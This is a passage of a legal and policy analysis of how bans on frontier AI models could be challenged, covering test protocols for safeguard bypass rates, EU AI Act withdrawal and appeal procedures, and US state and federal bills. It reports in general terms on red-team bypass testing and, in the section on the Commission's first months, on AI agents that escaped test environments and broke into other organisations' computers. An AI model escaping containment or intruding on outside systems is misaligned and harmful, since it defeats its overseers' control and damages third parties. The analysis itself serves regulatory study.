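If three bypass attempts succeed, the model stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof and returns if the agency has it, even though nobody disputes the test results. Even a filter that meets the legal standard can often land in the middle row. One with a true bypass rate of 0.5%, half the legal limit, would let at least one attempt through 78% of the time. The developer could reduce that risk by paying for a longer test. With 3,000 attempts, it could prove its case with up to 20 successful bypasses, and the same filter would pass about nine times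 in ten.

### What to fix before the test

If the two sides argue about the rules after seeing the results, each will favour the rules under which it wins. A review protocol should therefore settle at least six matters in advance.

1. **The model version.** The tester should record the exact build and which model answered each request. When Fable's filter blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, so a careless tester could count an answer from Opus as a failure of Fable's safeguards.
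2. **The safeguards.** To measure what the model can do, the tester turns them off. To measure what a customer can get, the tester needs the filters and account monitoring that customers face. The UK institute said that its 122 runs did not reflect commercial use, and a ban on a commercial product should not rest on such runs alone.
3. **The tools and human help.** Internet access or the ability to run code can turn a harmless answer into a working attack. The protocol should also say how much a person may correct the model, since Amazon's researchers did part of the work by hand.
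4. **The attempts.** Both sides should know how many there will be, which attacks the testers will use, how much time they have to invent new ones, and what counts as a success. Testers who can stop whenever they like may stop just after a success, which makes the rate look too high.
5. **The threshold.** It needs a baseline as well as a number.
6. **The burden of proof.** The protocol has to say who loses if the result falls in the middle row.

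A technical review can't require safeguards that are impossible to bypass. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* found that every system the institute had tested could be bypassed in some way, so that standard would keep all of them off the market.

Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 scale that scores a bypass on what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. The score can change as other tools improve. A bypass that made a model reveal Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone could find the flaw with other tools. It would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

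Under Anthropic's draft scale, a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, however broad or easy it is. This rule is based on Anthropic's main argument from June, and by the company's own test results, Amazon's bypass would probably have scored zero. The rule may be right, but a developer with a stake in the result should not set it. The draft does let reviewers raise a score, but not lower it, for reasons the scale misses, and Anthropic has asked for criticism. CNAS suggests similar measures and adds one for whether a bypass still works when the model carries out a long task by itself. It doesn't make any single measure decisive, which leaves more room for judgement and disagreement.

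Officials would still have to decide which grade justifies a ban, which requires a repair and which needs no action. They could publish those decisions without revealing the tests.

The burden of proof could change over time. A light burden makes sense for an emergency order that lasts a few days, because the agency may at first have only ten attempts and an alarming report, and it would be reckless to require 300 attempts before it can act. To keep the model off the market for longer, the agency should have to let a neutral tester run the agreed protocol and show that the result exceeds the threshold. If the developer has since changed the safeguards, it seems fair to make the developer prove that the repair works, because it knows the repair best and can pay for as many attempts as it needs.

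## Appeals under AI statutes in the EU, the American states and proposed federal law

The 2026 disputes over Anthropic's models arose under export and procurement laws that legislators wrote for other products. The EU and some American states now have statutes specifically for frontier AI. These statutes differ mainly in who has to go to court first.

### From classification to withdrawal in the EU

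The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

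A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The current text of *Article 52* lets the developer argue with its notification that its model is an exception. The developer has the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects its arguments, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The developer can then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only for reasons that have arisen since the designation. A mistake in the original decision doesn't qualify, so the developer would have to challenge it in court. The six-month wait is also almost four times as long as the leading model typically keeps its lead. Read literally, the right to reassessment applies only to models the Commission has designated, so it excludes those that were classified because they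 met the computing threshold.

Classification lets the Commission investigate a model's risks without first looking for a breach of the Act, though it doesn't restrict the model. A "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, for which the European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, can trigger an investigation. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give facts and reasons, but not to hear the developer first. Since an alert doesn't bind anyone, the developer would probably have to wait and challenge whatever the Commission did next.

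The Commission may next evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to investigate systemic risk, or when the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand the model's weights and as much access as the developer's own staff have. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, after considering any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is sound.

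The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' work. This is reasonable, since a developer that knew the tests could train its next model to pass them. But it leaves the developer without its own record of the tests. If the developer suspects that the testers used the wrong version of the model or corrected the model's commands, it has to rely on the Commission's logs to prove it.

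Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, these harsher measures do not require an evaluation and only have to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU institutions must act proportionately.

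Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding by a formal decision and declare the matter closed. Anthropic's negotiations with the Commerce Department in June ended in a similar bargain, but its specific terms are secret. A formal decision would at least give the developer a text to hold the Commission to.

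### The developer's right to answer

Article 94 gives developers basic rights taken from EU product-safety law. The Act's preamble calls these rights a "safeguard", in the copy published by Springlex (2024). Under Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company its remedies and the deadlines for using them. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

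Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably have failed the first requirement, because it gave a reason without the facts behind it. The Commission could have claimed urgency, as Lutnick might have, and cut off the models the same evening. But it would then have had to give Anthropic a hearing and a review, even if Anthropic didn't appeal.

Developers have more detailed rights when the Commission wants to fine them. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires it to send preliminary findings first. The developer has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file:

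- The developer itself gets the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.
- Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer hires can normally read the documents in full, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. They may not tell the developer what they read.
- Neither group has a right to the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, though the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove its case.

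This works better for a dispute over a rival's test results than for one over the developer's own model, where an outsider may miss a mistake. It is also unclear whether the testers' logs count as internal documents. If they do, a developer that had to turn off its own logging might never see a full record of the test.

Under Article 78, authorities may demand only the information they strictly need from a developer, and must keep source code and other trade secrets confidential. The regulation extends these duties to outside experts.

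The rules on access to the file apply only to fines. A developer that has to withdraw its best model may lose far more than the maximum fine, yet product-safety law gives it only a shorter list of rights. It could also rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to legitimate secrecy. The regulation's preamble cites that right, so the Commission would find it hard to argue that it applies only to fines.

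The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage. It can do so on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The regulation sets no time limit on these measures.

A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself the power to impose an emergency ban. The Act lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, which doesn't obviously include such a ban. In the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms, the legislators wrote interim measures into the main law. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already lets it take models off the market and that the regulation only settles how to do so quickly. But Article 93 provides for requests, while the regulation provides for decisions, so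 the developer's argument looks at least respectable.

### Whether a developer can challenge a "request" at once

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a company ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, but not advice or a preparatory step. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice held that a company can challenge a measure if its binding legal effects clearly change the company's legal position. IBM lost because it had sued over a statement of objections, a preparatory step that only begins the process of deciding whether there was a breach.

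The word "request" suggests that a developer may refuse. The Act distinguishes requests from decisions, since the Commission makes commitments binding "by decision". In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to review a recommendation on online gambling because neither its wording nor its content showed any intention to bind the member states.

However, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 request, whereas nobody could have been fined for ignoring the gambling recommendation. In *Deutsche Post v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice even allowed a challenge to a demand for information that carried no penalty, because the law made it binding. The Act's preamble also describes requests as a way of enforcing developers' duties. Developers can therefore probably challenge a request to withdraw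 a named model by a fixed date as soon as they receive it.

The alternative reading would force the developer to withdraw the model without a ruling, or to refuse and risk a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover to get one. The EU's guarantee of effective judicial protection is a strong reason to avoid that reading.

Waiting for the fine would also be risky. A company that clearly could have challenged a decision but missed the deadline generally can't dispute its validity later. A prudent developer would therefore sue over the request straight away, much as Anthropic filed a second, protective petition in the Pentagon case. If the court ruled that the request wasn't binding, the developer would have spent money on legal fees but settled the question.

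The position at each stage is roughly this:

| Step | Developer's chance to answer | Immediate challenge in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of arguments against classification | When it notifies the Commission | Probably |
| Designation by the Commission | Reassessment after six months, on new reasons | Yes |
| Alert from the scientific panel | None required | Probably not |
| Decision demanding access to the model | Objections to the outside experts | Yes |
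| Request to withdraw the model | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Probably |
| Emergency ban | Possibly only afterwards | Yes |
| Fine | At least 21 days, with access to the file | Yes |

### What the General Court can do

A developer has two months from notification to sue, plus 10 days that the court's rules add for distance. If it received a withdrawal request on 16 March 2027, it would have to file by 26 May. Its customers would rarely be able to sue, because anyone other than the addressee of a decision normally has to show that it affects them individually, almost as if it were addressed to them. Being one of many users is not enough. Legion would probably have failed this test.

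The court can annul a withdrawal if the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule, misused its powers or infringed any other rule of EU law, including proportionality. The court reviews only legality, but its review can be quite searching. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. Judges still leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions.

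*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how that discretion might work for a suspected danger. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make human infections harder to treat, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban. It held that the institutions may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. If they reject their experts' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. So if the AI Act's scientific panel thought a model safe enough, the Commission could still have it withdrawn, but it would have to explain in detail why the panel was wrong.

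If a developer wins, the court annuls the request but can't write a milder one or approve the model with conditions. The Commission has to comply with the ruling and may then issue a better-reasoned request.

The court has wider power over fines. Its "unlimited jurisdiction" lets it cancel, reduce or increase them. For example, it could agree that a developer broke the Act but find that the Commission exaggerated how serious the breach was, and set a new amount itself. Asking for this review carries a small risk, since the court slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemical company BASF in 2007. The court therefore reviews a fine more fully than a ban, which is the wrong way round if the ban does more damage. The usual defence is that judges are good at setting penalties and less good at deciding whether a product is safe.

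Suing does not suspend the Commission's decision. To have it suspended, the developer must ask the court's president for interim relief and show a plausible case, urgency and a balance of interests in its favour. Financial loss rarely counts as urgent unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently damage its market position.

Amazon's challenge to a duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of its advertising shows how hard it can be to have a rule suspended while a court hears the case. The General Court's president suspended the duty in September 2023, but six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that decision. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but thought the public interest in the law's aims was more important. A judge who takes that view of an advertising archive is unlikely to let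 a developer resume selling a model suspected of being a cyberweapon.

The case itself takes months or years. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act in November 2023 and lost eight months later, on an expedited schedule. In January 2013, the Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying a rival, TNT, partly on the basis of an economic model whose final version UPS never saw. The General Court annulled the decision for that reason in March 2017, but by then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS sued for compensation, which EU law allows for a sufficiently serious breach, and lost because it hadn't proved that the mistake caused its losses. A developer that wasn't shown how testers scored its model could also win its appeal too late to benefit and then fail to get compensation.

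### The Commission's first four months

The AI Office has directly enforced the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office began by demanding information. According to Mondaq, one set of demands covered safety, outside testing and monitoring, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

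Mondaq dates these demands to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a developer, because a company may decline to answer a simple request under EU competition law, and Mondaq says the same of simple requests about AI systems. For general-purpose models, though, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for failing to answer.

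The Commission then turned to incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described them in October as the Act's first enforcement test. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said her officials had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

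The replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*, an article on the French technology site KultureGeek that relied largely on Bloomberg. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. The power to withdraw a model, which the Commission had mentioned publicly in September, therefore remained a threat it had not used.

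If the proceedings go ahead, the first legal argument may be about whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the companies could argue that the incidents happened during tests and fall outside it. But Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from "development" as well as use, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The answer may differ for a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong. A court would decide for itself whether the Act applies, because that is a question of legal interpretation rather than technical judgement.

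Politics may also affect the outcome. Bloomberg notes that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, while *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups are pressing EU leaders for full enforcement. A developer might achieve more through US trade negotiators than through the General Court, although only a court ruling would help later developers.

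### State laws that make the government sue first

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and he must bring a civil action to recover it rather than impose it himself.

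This shifts the burden of proof to the state. The attorney general has to file a complaint that sets out the alleged facts, hand over evidence before trial and persuade a court that a violation probably occurred. The court hears witnesses and finds the facts itself, without the deference that a federal agency gets. If the developer loses, it can appeal in the ordinary way. Its model stays on sale throughout, so delay disadvantages the state.

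The arguments would also differ from those in the June dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied. A court hearing that case would mainly interpret the framework and would not have to decide whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

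The same would be true if an auditor working under California's 2026 laws on AI auditors reported a failure. The report could be important evidence, but under SB 53 the attorney general would still have to prove the violation, and the developer could question the auditor's method in court.

The judge can seal trade secrets and limit who reads them. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they explain in general terms what they removed. A state court is less well equipped to handle classified evidence, because the federal government controls the documents and the clearances.

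New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and here too the attorney general sues for them. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A developer could presumably contest that office's decisions under Article 78 of New York's civil practice rules (unrelated to Article 78 of the EU AI Act). The developer would normally have four months to do so, and the court would mostly consider only whether the decision was lawful.

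The wording of the penalty provisions in Illinois's SB 315, and in any later state law, can determine who has to go to court. If the state "recovers" a penalty in a civil action, it has to prove its case first, but if an agency "assesses" the penalty, the developer may have to start the litigation, as in the EU.

The weakness of making the state sue first is that a $1 million penalty is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, and a trial may end long after a dangerous model has done its damage. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger version, SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The state would still have carried the burden, but it could have stopped a model within days if a judge agreed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,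 but removed it in later negotiations with the governor.

### Federal bills

The main federal proposals would go further than the state laws by requiring government review before release. In December 2024 five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department to screen frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

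Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

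The bill has no appeal clause. It doesn't name a reviewing body, set a deadline for a decision or say how a court should handle secret test results. A developer would have to fall back on the APA, which would still leave it much better off than under export law. But the developer would first need a final decision to challenge, and the bill makes one harder to get than it should be. The ban follows from the developer's own failure to comply, so the department might never issue an order and could instead say that the developer had not yet handed over enough.

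The developer could then release the model and defend itself in court, risking fines of $1 million a day or more, or ask a court to declare that it had complied. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court has held that penalties may not be so heavy that nobody dares to test a law. That principle might help a small laboratory, but a company that earns many millions a day would have a harder time arguing that the fines deterred it from challenging the law.

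Congress also can't simply copy the European Commission's power to impose fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had to go before a jury to seek civil penalties for fraud. The ruling's reach beyond fraud is uncertain, but an American AI agency might have to sue for its fines, as California does.

The differences between these laws are easiest to see side by side:

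| | Who reviews | Time limits | How deeply | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, withdrawal | General Court | Two months and 10 days to sue; none for the ruling | Legality | Court chooses a safeguard, such as a summary |
| AI Act, fine | General Court | The same | Legality, and the amount afresh | Outside lawyers and experts can read most of the file |
| SB 53, penalty | California court | State must sue first | Facts and law afresh | Sealing and protective orders |
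| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | None named; a federal district court under the APA | Normally six years to sue; none for the ruling | Legality | No provision |

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They could base its appeal clause on the one in FASCSA, but they would probably want to add a deadline for the judgment and let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence.

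### Who wants a blocking statute

When Anthropic objected to the June order, it also called for a fair statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. Developers have an interest in such a process, and large ones can more easily afford the lawyers and test reports it requires than small ones can. But Anthropic is also asking Congress to create a power that could be used against it, which makes its request more credible than a general complaint about regulation.

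Some critics think a process like this would be too slow. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model law in 2024 under which a new agency would license the most capable models and have emergency powers to stop dangerous ones. Officials may well need such powers when someone is already misusing a model. But before a model is released, waiting costs the developer money without exposing anyone to an attack, so a statute could reasonably require the hearing first.

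Under Secretary Kessler thinks the government has what it needs for now. According to S&P Global, he said at the July hearing that he expected more rules on frontier releases, and pointed to the President's June order as the current framework. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward under a voluntary scheme.

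Kessler's position keeps officials flexible, which is valuable because a statute that named today's dangers or computing thresholds could be out of date within a year. But Congress can leave the technical thresholds to an agency and still set the procedure in statute, as the EU largely has. A developer's right to see and answer the grounds for a ban doesn't depend on how many operations went into training.

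Others want no blocking power at all. They fear that officials will use it against companies they dislike, or that established developers will use the rules to keep out smaller ones. The Pentagon dispute makes the first fear hard to dismiss. But even without a new statute, officials would keep the powers they used in 2026. Commerce could still send an is-informed letter, and developers would still be largely unable to challenge it in court. Opponents of licensing who want to protect developers would therefore also have to seek narrower export laws, or at least the repeal of those laws' exemption from ordinary judicial review.
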